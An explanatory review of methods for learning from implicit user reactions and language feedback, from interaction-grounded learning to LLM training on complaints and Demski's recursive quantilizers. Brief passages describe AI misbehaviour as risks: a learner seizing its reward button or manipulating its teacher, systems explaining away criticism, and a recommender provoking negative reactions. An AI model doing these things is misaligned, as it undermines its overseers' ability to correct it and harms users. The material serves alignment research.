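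The newer method is also unreliable. With 10% noise, its accuracy varied by 10 to 16 points between runs. Accuracy also depended heavily on β. Without noise, it was 56% when β was 0, 82% when β was 10 and 73% when β was 20. The researchers could see which value worked best because they had the true labels, but a learner that never sees a reward can't tune β this way.

### When each person reacts differently

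The methods so far assume that everyone expresses the same verdict in the same way, which is clearly false on a website. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, and in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Maghakian and colleagues allow for differences between users, but assume that each user reacts in the same way to everything they like.

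The learner can no longer compare signals across situations, because the user is part of the situation. Instead, it infers from the user and their reaction which item the system probably showed. Maghakian and colleagues call this inverse kinematics, after the robotics problem of working backwards from a robot's position to the movement that produced it.

Suppose the system shows a reader one of ten articles at random, so each has a probability of 10%, and the reader likes only one of them. If the reader gives the reaction they reserve for things they like, the probability of the article they like rises to 100%. If they give an indifferent reaction, each of the other nine has a probability of 11%. The learner treats a reaction as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the article shown. An indifferent reaction can't do this if the reader is indifferent more than half the time,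 because a reaction that common can at most double the probability of any one article. The rule works whether the reader shows approval by clicking, commenting or closing the page.

But this method can't distinguish love from hate, because both are rare and both point to particular articles. Maghakian and colleagues found that a version with two verdicts sometimes learned to provoke obviously negative reactions. They switched to three verdicts, for satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied, and required one signal that a satisfied user never gives, such as a dislike. A meaningful reaction counts as −1/α if it includes that signal and +1 otherwise, where α is the proportion of dissatisfied users who give the signal. With α = 0.5, half of the dissatisfied reactions count as −2 and the other half count as +1, so the average for a hated item is still negative.

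In their first test, 100 simulated users responded with 100 different words. Half of the users gave the words the opposite meaning to the other half, and the algorithm correctly sorted the users and the words into two groups. A second test simulated readers of five news organisations, based on Facebook posts from 2016. The new method gave all five groups a similar experience. A policy that maximised comments, which Facebook had once promoted, increased dissatisfaction in three of the groups. But the researchers had to estimate the readers' true verdicts, and the simulated readers' reactions depended only on their group and verdict, as the method assumes.

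The third test is better evidence because it used millions of real interactions with an image recommender. The users' true verdicts were unknown, so the researchers looked for more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes than under the existing system, which used a hand-designed reward. The version with two verdicts increased dislikes by about 34%. The version with three did not clearly differ from the existing system on any measure, and it did better than a policy that simply maximised clicks, even on clicks. Matching a hand-designed reward without having to design one is useful, though the researchers still had to supply the dislike signal.

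Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first guarantees for this setting. They return to two verdicts and assume that, in every situation, the actions' expected rewards add up to at most α, where α < K/2 (this α is unrelated to the one above). They also assume that the best action succeeds with probability at least θ, where θ > α/(K − α). With ten actions and α = 1, the best action has to succeed more than one time in nine.

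Zhang and colleagues found that rules with a sharp cutoff are sensitive to small errors in the model. If ten articles include one that the reader always likes, these rules set the cutoff for the probability of the article shown at 100%. A perfect model would output 100% after a positive reaction, but a model that has learned from limited data might output 99%, and the reward would drop from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues replace the cutoff with a ramp. In this example, the reward rises steadily from 0 at a probability of 56% to 1 at 100%, so 80% gives 0.55 and small errors in the model change the reward only slightly.

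When the model is accurate, the decoded reward never exceeds the true reward, and the two are equal for the best action. The decoder may underestimate mediocre actions, but the best action still has the highest decoded reward. The regret grows with T^(2/3), as it does for E2G.

In their digit test, a correct guess produced a picture of the digit one above the true one, and a wrong guess produced the digit one below, so the same picture could follow either a correct or a wrong guess. The better algorithm reached 90.3% with the ramp and 89.4% with a cutoff. A second algorithm, which stopped exploring after a fixed period, reached 75.9% and 72.6%. The ramp did better with both algorithms, but the differences were smaller than the variation between the four runs.

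They also tested the method on text. The learner chose among five answers to a question, one from a larger language model and four from a much smaller one. A language model playing the user then wrote a reaction, having been instructed to be satisfied with the larger model's answer and unsatisfied with the others. The learner improved using only these reactions, and its decoded reward stayed below the true one, as the theory implies. Real users are probably harder to read than a model told to sound pleased or displeased.

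### One reaction after several steps

All of these methods deal with single actions. But an assistant that books a table has to ask questions first, and the customer may react only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* covers this case. The learner moves through a series of states, and the teacher reacts once. The reaction depends on the context, the final state and whether the last action was right in that state, but not on how the learner reached that state.

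The learner builds its decoder in three stages. It first learns how to reach each final state, which needs no feedback from the teacher because the learner can observe which state it has reached. It ignores states that it can hardly ever reach. Next, it goes to each remaining final state many times, takes a random last action each time, and trains a model to predict that action from the teacher's reaction. Finally, it turns the predictions into rewards with a ramp like the one in the 2024 paper. It then uses these rewards to learn a policy for the whole task.

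In some final states, every action is equally good or bad, such as when a chatbot is stuck answering "I don't know". The reaction then doesn't depend on the action, so the model makes the same prediction for every action. The learner can recognise such a state but can't work out its value, because the feedback doesn't show whether it is better or worse than other states. The designer has to set the value, probably to 0 for a useless answer.

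The regret grows as T^(3/4), so halving the average loss per episode takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many for single actions. The difference comes from the extra exploration needed to reach the final states.

In a small test with three steps and five actions, the teacher's signal had the opposite meaning in 30% of the episodes, depending on the context. The best possible policy succeeds 72.9% of the time, and after 40,000 episodes the learner's average was close to 70%. The researchers also built a test from about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, in which the learner had to choose a clarifying question and then a booking. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong options, which were overly vague questions and bookings with incorrect details, so they may have been easier to rule out than a real assistant's mistakes.

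### Which of these assumptions a real teacher would satisfy

| Method | What the signal may depend on besides the verdict | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Nothing | A baseline that is usually wrong |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | The action | For each action, a baseline under which it is usually wrong or usually right |
| Hu and colleagues | Nothing, in theory | That the policy that collected the data is usually wrong |
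| Maghakian and colleagues | The user | That users are usually indifferent, and a signal that is never positive |
| Zhang and colleagues | The situation, including the user | That fewer than half the actions are right on average, and one is right often enough |

The assumption about the baseline is the easiest to justify, because a designer often knows that a random guess will usually be wrong, as with digits or bookings. The assumption is less safe for matters of taste. Someone who enjoys most music would approve of more than half the songs a random player chose, and the learner would mistake their approval for a complaint.

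The assumption about what the signal depends on is harder to satisfy. A person with fixed words for praise and criticism comes close to satisfying it, but someone who says "not that song" after one mistake and "too loud" after another does not, because the words depend on the action. The 2022 method allows this, as long as the person would say the same thing about the same action in every situation. Maghakian and colleagues allow different people to react differently, but they acknowledge that a person's reactions can also depend on the content. A reader may be glad to have read an article about an injustice and still respond with the angry face. They consider the problem intractable if the signal can depend on the user and the content in any way.

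All the methods also assume that the teacher's verdict on an action stays the same throughout learning. Teachers who judge improvement break this assumption because they praise mediocre actions early on, and the decoder would learn to treat those actions as right. People may also change their signals as the learner gets better, as the architects did in the brick-building game. Xie and colleagues leave open what happens when a teacher adapts the signals to help the learner.

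Such decoders can also need a lot of feedback. If a person judged one action every three seconds, the 60,000 guesses in the digit experiment would take 50 hours, and nearly all of them would be wrong. The consistency method found its first target after about 85 moves, although it had only 25 targets to choose from. Such decoders therefore suit a website with millions of users much better than a robot with one teacher. Only the image recommender experiment used real people's reactions.

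## Language models as readers of user reactions

E2G needed thousands of guesses to find out which of two pictures meant "correct". A language model can interpret the reply "That's not what I asked" from the start, because developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. People who write that sentence have usually just received a wrong answer.

This pretraining serves much the same purpose as calibration. The model learns what words mean from text written by millions of people, so the sign ambiguity disappears as long as the user means roughly what those people meant by the same words. The weak version of the bootstrapping problem remains, because the model can still misinterpret a particular reply.

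### What people write when an answer disappoints them

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and saying how to fix it, or asking for something that was missing.

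In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, where they used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages. Messages that retried a request and included feedback made up 26.5% of the total, and praise made up 1.3%.

Detecting the feedback automatically was harder. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, whole conversations and some worked examples. About 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had found. A system may therefore be able to interpret feedback from the start but still do so poorly.

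Users complained mostly about poor answers and rarely about refusals. Fewer than 3% of the chatbots' answers were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether the user complained, gave praise or did neither.

Praise was a worse guide, since requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In examples the researchers examined, users praised the chatbot for going along with an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A model that interprets this praise as approval is correct, but developers would not want to train on it.

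### Why complaints helped on one benchmark and not another

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, in one version from the request alone and in another from the request, the first answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 then graded the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat's complaints:

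| Model and benchmark | Before training | New answers written from the request alone | New answers that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench and worsened them on WildBench. With complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna improved slightly on MT-Bench, Mistral did not improve, and both models again did worse on WildBench.

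The researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. Training on particular failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely. The second fits better with Vicuna scoring lower than it did before training, because feedback that was merely useless would probably not have made it worse.

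### Mistakes that the model cannot see

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but that LLM graders fail to detect its value. They took 500 difficult questions with strong answers and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in the answers by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing one name with another, or reversing a condition. Gemini also wrote the complaint a user might make about each error.

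Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then rewrote every flawed answer, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each rewrite fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Rewrites that fixed the problem | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
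| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The paper reports a similar gap for Qwen3-8B on the planted errors, 49.2% versus 80.8%. Even a complaint that something was wrong, with no further detail, raised Gemini 3 Flash slightly, from 86.3% to 89.7%.

The results for real complaints are much weaker evidence than those for planted errors, because the automatic check agreed much less with human annotators. Its kappa was 0.24 on real complaints and 0.81 on planted errors, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The check also measured whether the rewrite had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has seen the complaint.

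The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two rewrites without seeing the complaint. They looked only at cases where the rewrite that used the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not, so one choice was correct. On planted errors, the judge chose correctly 80.9% of the time for Qwen3-8B's rewrites but only 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's. On real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. In the remaining cases, it preferred the faulty rewrite or called a tie. Rewrites made without the complaint contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

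Judges were least accurate on errors they would have missed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's rewrites, it was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the planted error without the user's complaint, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed the complaint.

This may explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, since they also relied on automatic graders. But the same grader scored both of their benchmarks, and the scores on MT-Bench went up, so for this explanation to work, the grader would have to miss much more on hard questions than on easy ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models. They expect their findings to hold in training but haven't shown it.

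The finding matters because a user's reply is worth learning from only if it contains something the model could not have worked out from the question and its own answer. The most valuable replies are therefore about mistakes the model can't detect on its own, and in those cases it also can't check whether it has understood the reply.

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer being right, and the user complains. If users complain after 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the probability that the answer is right falls to 60%. If they complain after 30% of right answers instead of 10%, it falls only to 82%. Nothing in the conversation shows which kind of user the model has. If the model assumes the wrong kind and then trains on its conclusions, the training will make it more confident in its error.

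### Rewriting the answer and filtering the result

Jin and colleagues use users' complaints to create pairs of answers for training. When a user asks again with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites its earlier answer to take the feedback into account, and the rewrite is marked as better than the original. The training example also includes a short description of the user, such as a preference for statistics and concrete evidence, which a language model writes from the user's past conversations. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

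Many requests get no feedback. For each of these, the model writes 64 answers, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's description. The best and worst answers form a pair.

OpenAI's o3 judged the models' answers against ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held out from training. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of the time, a model trained on rewrites made without the feedback won 46.3%, and a model trained on rewrites that used it won 52.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new answers, and the users' feedback added about six percentage points. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the answers of the model trained on feedback to those of the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

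Before training, the system discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original. Without this filter and a second quality filter, the gain in the test with o3 shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that replies are noisy and need filtering.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that if the reward model misses the same problems as other automatic judges, it will discard some rewrites because it can't detect the problems they fix. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because o3 may miss the same problems. The learner in this system relies on more than its own interpretation, but its progress depends heavily on the fixed reward model.

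### Comparing an answer with the one the model would write in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's reply. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes an answer y to the conversation so far, x.
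2. The user replies with o.
3. The same model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer, a word or part of a word, if it had known the reply beforehand.
4. Training makes the tokens that the reply has made more likely more common, and the others rarer.

The score for the i-th token is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where π is the model's probability and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before that token. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% originally and 5% once the model has seen the complaint. Its score is log(0.05/0.6) ≈ −2.5, so training makes the comma much less likely, while "YES" keeps its place.

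The model can learn from a single complaint which part of its answer was wrong, but it learns almost nothing from an irrelevant reply. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the scores for a whole answer add up to the user's latent reward minus a normalising term.

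The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, mostly by one to three points. Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but lost about one point on difficult maths and coding questions. They conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret the replies reliably.

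They also tested personalisation. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, an automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time. When the user's taste suddenly reversed, the model adapted. But Qwen3-8B served as both the user and the judge, and the trained model was Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, so it had little trouble understanding the user.

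The method has no outside check, so it can work only as well as the model interprets users' reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish an honest user from one who is steering the model towards harmful answers.

### Deciding how far a complaint should reach

A user's reply can be correct and still mislead a model that learns from it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that treats this as a correction will start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In the researchers' real data, only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

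SLIFT, the method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sorts the parts of a reply by how far they should reach. A frozen copy of the original model first splits the reply into single points. It then looks at each point next to the original request, without the rest of the conversation, and assigns it one of three labels:

- Fix means that every fully valid answer to the request would have to satisfy the point, as with a factual correction or a length limit that the user had set.
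- Spec means that the point is compatible with the request but optional, such as a wish for a comparison with a kitchen.
- Null means that the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, as when the user asks for an unrelated poem.

When Qwen3-8B sorted real replies this way, it labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null, so only about a fifth of them changed the model's default behaviour.

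Li and colleagues train two small add-ons to the frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points with a version of SDPO, minimising at each token

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{G}\,\|\,p^{H})+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{G}\,\|\,p^{B})$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here p^G is the Generalist's prediction, p^H is the original model's prediction when it can see the Fix points, and p^B is its prediction without them. The second term keeps the Generalist close to its old behaviour. If there are only two candidates for the next word and the Fix points lower the original model's probability for the first from 60% to 5%, the loss is lowest when the Generalist gives that word a probability of about 14%.

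The second add-on, the Specialist, learns from the Spec points. It receives a request and the Generalist's answer, and either keeps the answer or writes a short note about an optional improvement suited to the request. The Generalist then uses the note to revise its answer once. The training examples include many answers that need no change. Without them, Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions exactly, fell from 86.4 to 72.2 because the Specialist kept suggesting changes to answers that were already right.

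On 15,000 real replies, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7. Sending both kinds of point through the Generalist gave 82.9 and 44.6, almost no gain. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from separating the two kinds.

Li and colleagues also ran SDPO on the same replies, using each whole reply. The resulting model scored below the untrained model on all four of their tests, with 79.8 on IFEval. This contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues' results for the same base model. The two teams used different data and training settings, and Li and colleagues had an interest in a competing method, so the disagreement is unresolved.

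A separate language model agreed with 83% to 85% of SLIFT's labels on real replies, and with 88% to 93% on replies that another model wrote while playing a user. The same model rated 97% of the simulated replies as relevant, specific and practical enough to learn from, compared with 50% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how well all of these methods work.

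The labels depend on what the frozen model treats as a valid answer. If it misinterprets what a request requires, it will label a necessary correction as Spec or Null, and no reply can correct that error because the model is frozen.

### Polite people and failed attempts

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly learns from reactions. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, spent each day on 30 tasks in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Its score on a fixed exam started at about 13 out of 100. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the score reached about 62 within a week and stayed there.

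Kongsilp replaced the true outcome with a second small model that interprets the user's reaction without access to what the learner did. It gives a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or labels the reaction unclear. The learner trains on attempts that score 100 or 80, and tries again after a 20 or a 0.

The simulated users behaved more like people than the usual ones do, so some gave up politely. One user left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" after the learner had bought nothing, and the second version of the reader gave that conversation a score of 100. Three of the five learners trained with that reader collapsed after the first night, when each had learned from one to three such failures.

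The third version first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which rules out sarcasm, settling for second best and thanks for the effort. It then chooses a score. The learner ignores the reaction unless the third version is confident in both decisions.

On the same recorded reactions, the second version mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, and the third mistook 1.0%. However, the third recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second. The test somewhat favours the third version, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing the second fail, and its labelling guide included a give-up almost identical to the one above.

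Both versions learned from labels produced by a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. This model also misread reactions, so using a larger model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Kongsilp had it write reactions of particular kinds and then label them. Even with the stricter guide, it labeled as approval half of the politely unhappy reactions, half of the sarcastic ones and a quarter of those where the user was settling for less.

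With the third version, four of the five learners were at 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that learners reached with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They were getting about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for learners with the true outcome, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

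Interpreting a reaction correctly is also not enough when the user is wrong about the result, as Lang and Forré found for teachers with false beliefs. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see the database in which their bookings changed, so they often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed. The reader interpreted these thanks correctly, and 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After learning from the reader's judgments, a somewhat larger learner completed 4% of the exam tasks, down from 23%. Learning from the true outcome also lowered its score, to 13%, partly because most of the lessons came from a single kind of task.

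All the users were simulated, and the models were tiny and mainly learned to finish a purchase in the shop, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models. But the argument about customers who can't see the result doesn't depend on model size.

### Teaching a model to use corrections

All these methods assume the model already has the ability to understand corrections. Cook, Antognini and colleagues train this ability in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026). A student model tries to solve a maths or coding problem in a conversation with a second model, which has either the correct answer or the results of tests on the student's code. The second model comments on each attempt but does not grade it. The conversation ends when the student produces a correct solution or runs out of turns, and the student gets a reward of 1 or 0 for the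 whole exchange.

The student has several conversations about the same problem, and training compares them. If two out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and the algorithm strengthens what the student wrote in each successful conversation about three times as much as it weakens what it wrote in each of the others. A student that misunderstands a correction usually fails to reach the answer, so training also continually tests how well it understands corrections.

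Cook and colleagues report that this works much better than training on successful conversations. Students trained on maths became better at using feedback on code, and vice versa. They also did better on requests that were missing information, even though every training problem had been complete from the start, and they made fewer premature attempts.

The researchers added an earlier stage, called Q-priming, to get the student to ask questions as well. At turn t, it has a 0.75^t probability of replacing a wrong attempt by the student with a question, which is 75% at the first turn and 42% at the third. The student model sees the correct answer when it writes these questions, which helps it ask about what matters. Later training refines this behavior.

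The method uses tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, so nobody has to judge whether the student understood. But the partner in training always knows the answer and always tries to help. Training on maths and code can't show whether the skill would carry over to someone who is mistaken, sarcastic or merely polite.

### When the interpreter changes along with the learner

Christiano and colleagues relied on a steady supply of new human comparisons to keep their reward model in line as the policy changed. Language models that learn from replies have several other arrangements for this:

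| Method | What interprets the reply | Does it change during training? | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with a filter | The model that writes the rewrites | No | An existing reward model, also fixed |
| SDPO | The learner itself | Yes, at every update | Only the model's prior understanding of language |
| SLIFT | A frozen copy of the original model | No | Freezing |
| Kongsilp's reader | A separate small model | No | Freezing, and ignoring unclear reactions |
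| Social meta-learning | The learner itself | Yes | Answers that a program or a known solution can check |

SDPO comes closest to training a reward model and a policy together on users' replies. The hindsight version of the model is a fixed target during each update, but the next update uses the changed model to interpret the next reply. If an update makes the model slightly worse at recognising complaints, nothing in the procedure restores that ability. The published runs are too short to show whether such errors build up.

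Kongsilp's experiments include a simple version of this arrangement over a much longer period. Some learners judged their own attempts, so the judge changed every night along with the learner. At first they improved almost as fast as learners trained on the true outcome, averaging 55 on day 7, but they fell to 27 by day 14. Learners that also saw the user's words when judging themselves did no better, averaging 23 on day 14. Five of this second kind continued for a year and ended at an average of 5, while one trained on the true outcome ended at 61.

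This result is a warning about unanchored joint training, but it isn't conclusive because the learners that judged themselves also trained on second attempts and on pairs of better and worse attempts. The learners given the true outcome did not, and this difference may explain part of the decline. Kongsilp also notes that others have reported gains from models that reward themselves, though only over a few rounds and with much larger models.

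Freezing the interpreter prevents this kind of decline, but a frozen interpreter can't detect its own mistakes. Kongsilp's second reader would have kept mistaking polite farewells for success. The readings improved only because Kongsilp compared them with the true outcomes, identified the error, and built a new reader.

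## Systems that revise how they read feedback

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no rule for interpreting feedback should be final, because any rule the designers write down will be wrong somewhere. Demski would like a learner to be able to repair its own interpreter, which Kongsilp had to do from outside.

Demski's main example is how people learn a language. Children hear adults make mistakes, yet they mostly learn correct usage. Native speakers recognise a bad sentence more reliably than they avoid producing one, and the grammar rules they can state have exceptions. No speaker, rulebook or dictionary is completely reliable, but nearly everyone learns the language. He thinks a machine should learn what people want in the same way, from many sources that are all fallible.

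Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021), in a review of the essay, object that language has no single correct usage for the learner to approach. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, and readers expect different things from different genres. This makes language a poor example of one hidden standard, but still a good example of learning without a perfect teacher.

### What the learner would have to accept

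The simplest of Demski's nine criteria is that no feedback is perfect, so the learner must allow for any single piece being wrong. Advise already does this in a limited way.

The learner should also accept uncertain feedback. Suppose it has good reasons to think there is only a 1% chance that a picture shows a cat, but the teacher is 90% sure it does. If the learner adopts the teacher's 90%, it discards its own evidence. Demski prefers that the teacher indicate only the direction and strength of the evidence. If the teacher's opinion multiplies the odds by nine, the probability rises from 1% to about 8%, and further evidence can move it either way.

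Reinterpretable feedback is a much stronger requirement, because the learner may be wrong about what the feedback means as well as how reliable it is. People who call something "weird" often mean it is unusual but sometimes mean it is bad. People who say they don't understand an idea may really be rejecting it. A learner should be able to discover this, or that a teacher's judgements get worse just before lunch. If it decides that the division between fruit and vegetables isn't useful, it should still keep whatever information the old labels contained. I-SABL and ABLUF fall well short of this.

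Finally, the learner should accept feedback on how it judges as well as on the results. The most accurate way to predict a reward is to predict when someone will press the reward button. A learner that acts on this prediction may try to take control of the button or manipulate the teacher. No reward can be evidence against this way of predicting, because it fits every reward. A teacher who could inspect the learner's reasoning could object to it directly, but this requires tools for understanding what goes on inside the learner, and Demski expects that to be hard.

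A learner has to generalise from a teacher's objections to its hypotheses. Suppose it gives three hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the first two are nearly identical programs. If the teacher rules out one of the pair, ordinary Bayesian updating raises the other from 30% to 43%, even though the teacher's objection probably applies to it as well. Demski wants the learner to work out what kinds of hypothesis the teacher objects to, since nobody could find and remove every bad one by hand.

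### Feedback about feedback

An interpreter that has to learn what "weird" means needs something to learn from. A second person might review its interpretations and write "that's a stretch" next to one. The system then needs a rule for interpreting that comment, and if it learns this rule too, it also has to interpret the feedback that teaches it the rule.

Demski describes the same regress for goals. Designers who can't write down what people value can build a machine that learns it, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that too, they have to specify how it should learn to learn. Each step seems to gain something but leaves a new rule at the top that nobody has checked. Armstrong responds to his own impossibility result by proposing to give the learner the right assumptions in advance, but Demski thinks designers would have to get these by learning as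 well.

Demski proposes a single learner that handles all the levels and shares what it learns between them, because if a separate supervisor corrected the rest of the system, nothing would correct the supervisor. For example, if people judge badly before lunch, the learner has reason to discount both their marks on its answers and their comments on its interpretations. A preference for simple explanations is also useful at nearly every level. Feedback on a few levels could therefore teach the learner something about all of them, including levels that no person comments on.

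Jérémy, Shimi and Collman are not convinced that this ends the regress. If one principle applies everywhere, the learner still needs feedback on whether it is applying the principle well. If one level judges itself, the result depends heavily on where it starts, and two such learners might reach different conclusions. They treat these as open problems and add that a research agenda doesn't have to contain the solution.

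### Judges that choose the next judges

Demski's attempted solution uses quantilizers, which are designed not to optimise fully. A quantilizer takes a scoring rule and a safe distribution, meaning a way of choosing at random that rarely leads to disaster. It then picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the options the safe distribution produces. Because it doesn't pursue the highest score, an error in the scoring rule does less damage.

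In the first version, a fixed translation determined how people's feedback changed the system. Even if the system became better at working out what people meant, it didn't use their feedback differently, which Demski counted as a serious failure. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) proposes a replacement in which the options are whole question-answering systems. People can ask each one ordinary questions, as well as how to score other systems and which systems would be safe to choose from.

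People supply the first scoring rule and the first safe distribution. The rule can be very crude, such as turning explicit marks into a score and ignoring any written comments. The process then runs in rounds:

$$D_1=Q(V_{\text{people}},S_{\text{people}}),\qquad D_{n+1}=Q(V_n,S_n)$$

Q is the quantilizer, and D₁ is the collection of systems it tends to choose in the first round. Each later round draws two systems independently from the current collection Dₙ, one to supply the scoring rule Vₙ and the other to supply the safe distribution Sₙ. No system judges itself, and the rounds continue until another round would change nothing.

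Demski wants the design to combine "robust listening", which means that people can always correct the system, with "arbitrary reinterpretation", which means that the system can revise its whole understanding of what people meant. These aims are hard to reconcile because a system with unlimited freedom to reinterpret feedback can explain away any criticism.

Suppose a teacher gives harsh marks in the morning and later writes, "Ignore what I said this morning." The initial rule for interpreting feedback counts those marks and ignores the comment. But the marks as a whole favour systems that understand language, and once those systems interpret the feedback, they can read the comment and discount the morning's marks.

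Suppose some systems dismiss every criticism of themselves as a misunderstanding. People can mark this behaviour as bad, and because the first rule takes those marks literally, it removes such systems before they can judge anything. People can also mark down systems that fail to penalise this behaviour in others. The process therefore always starts with a literal interpretation of feedback, but a more careful interpretation determines the final result.

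This guarantee holds only if all the feedback goes through the literal first round, so the whole process would have to be repeated whenever someone adds a comment. That would take too much compute, so the practical version trains approximations that need less and adds feedback along the way. After many rounds on little feedback, a system may become so confident in its own interpretation that it treats new corrections as people's mistakes. Demski suggests running few rounds at first and restarting often, but admits that it is hard to know when a system has gone too far to correct.

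### How the rounds could go wrong

Quantilizers limit risk, but Demski points out that repeating them removes the limit. If a safe distribution leads to disaster with probability c, choosing from its best-scoring fraction q leads to disaster with probability at most c/q. With c at 0.1% and q at 10%, the risk is at most 1%. If each new safe distribution carries the maximum risk from the round before, the limit rises to 10% after the second round and 100% after the third.

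The total risk could stay small if each round made the judges better at spotting disasters. If the risk were 1% in the first round and halved every time, the total would never exceed 2%. Demski suggests making such an improvement a condition for continuing. But the current judges would have to estimate the risk, so a single bad estimate could let the process continue when it shouldn't.

The process can also settle on the wrong values. Many sets of values are internally consistent, and a system that holds one of them will tend to choose successors that hold it too. Suppose one in a million of the systems in the first safe distribution has the intended values, and one in a thousand has some other consistent set that would be disastrous. To find a system with the intended values, the quantilizer must choose from roughly the best millionth. The limit on the risk of disaster, c/q, is then 1,000,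 which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Avoiding disaster would depend almost entirely on how well the first scoring rule told the two kinds of system apart.

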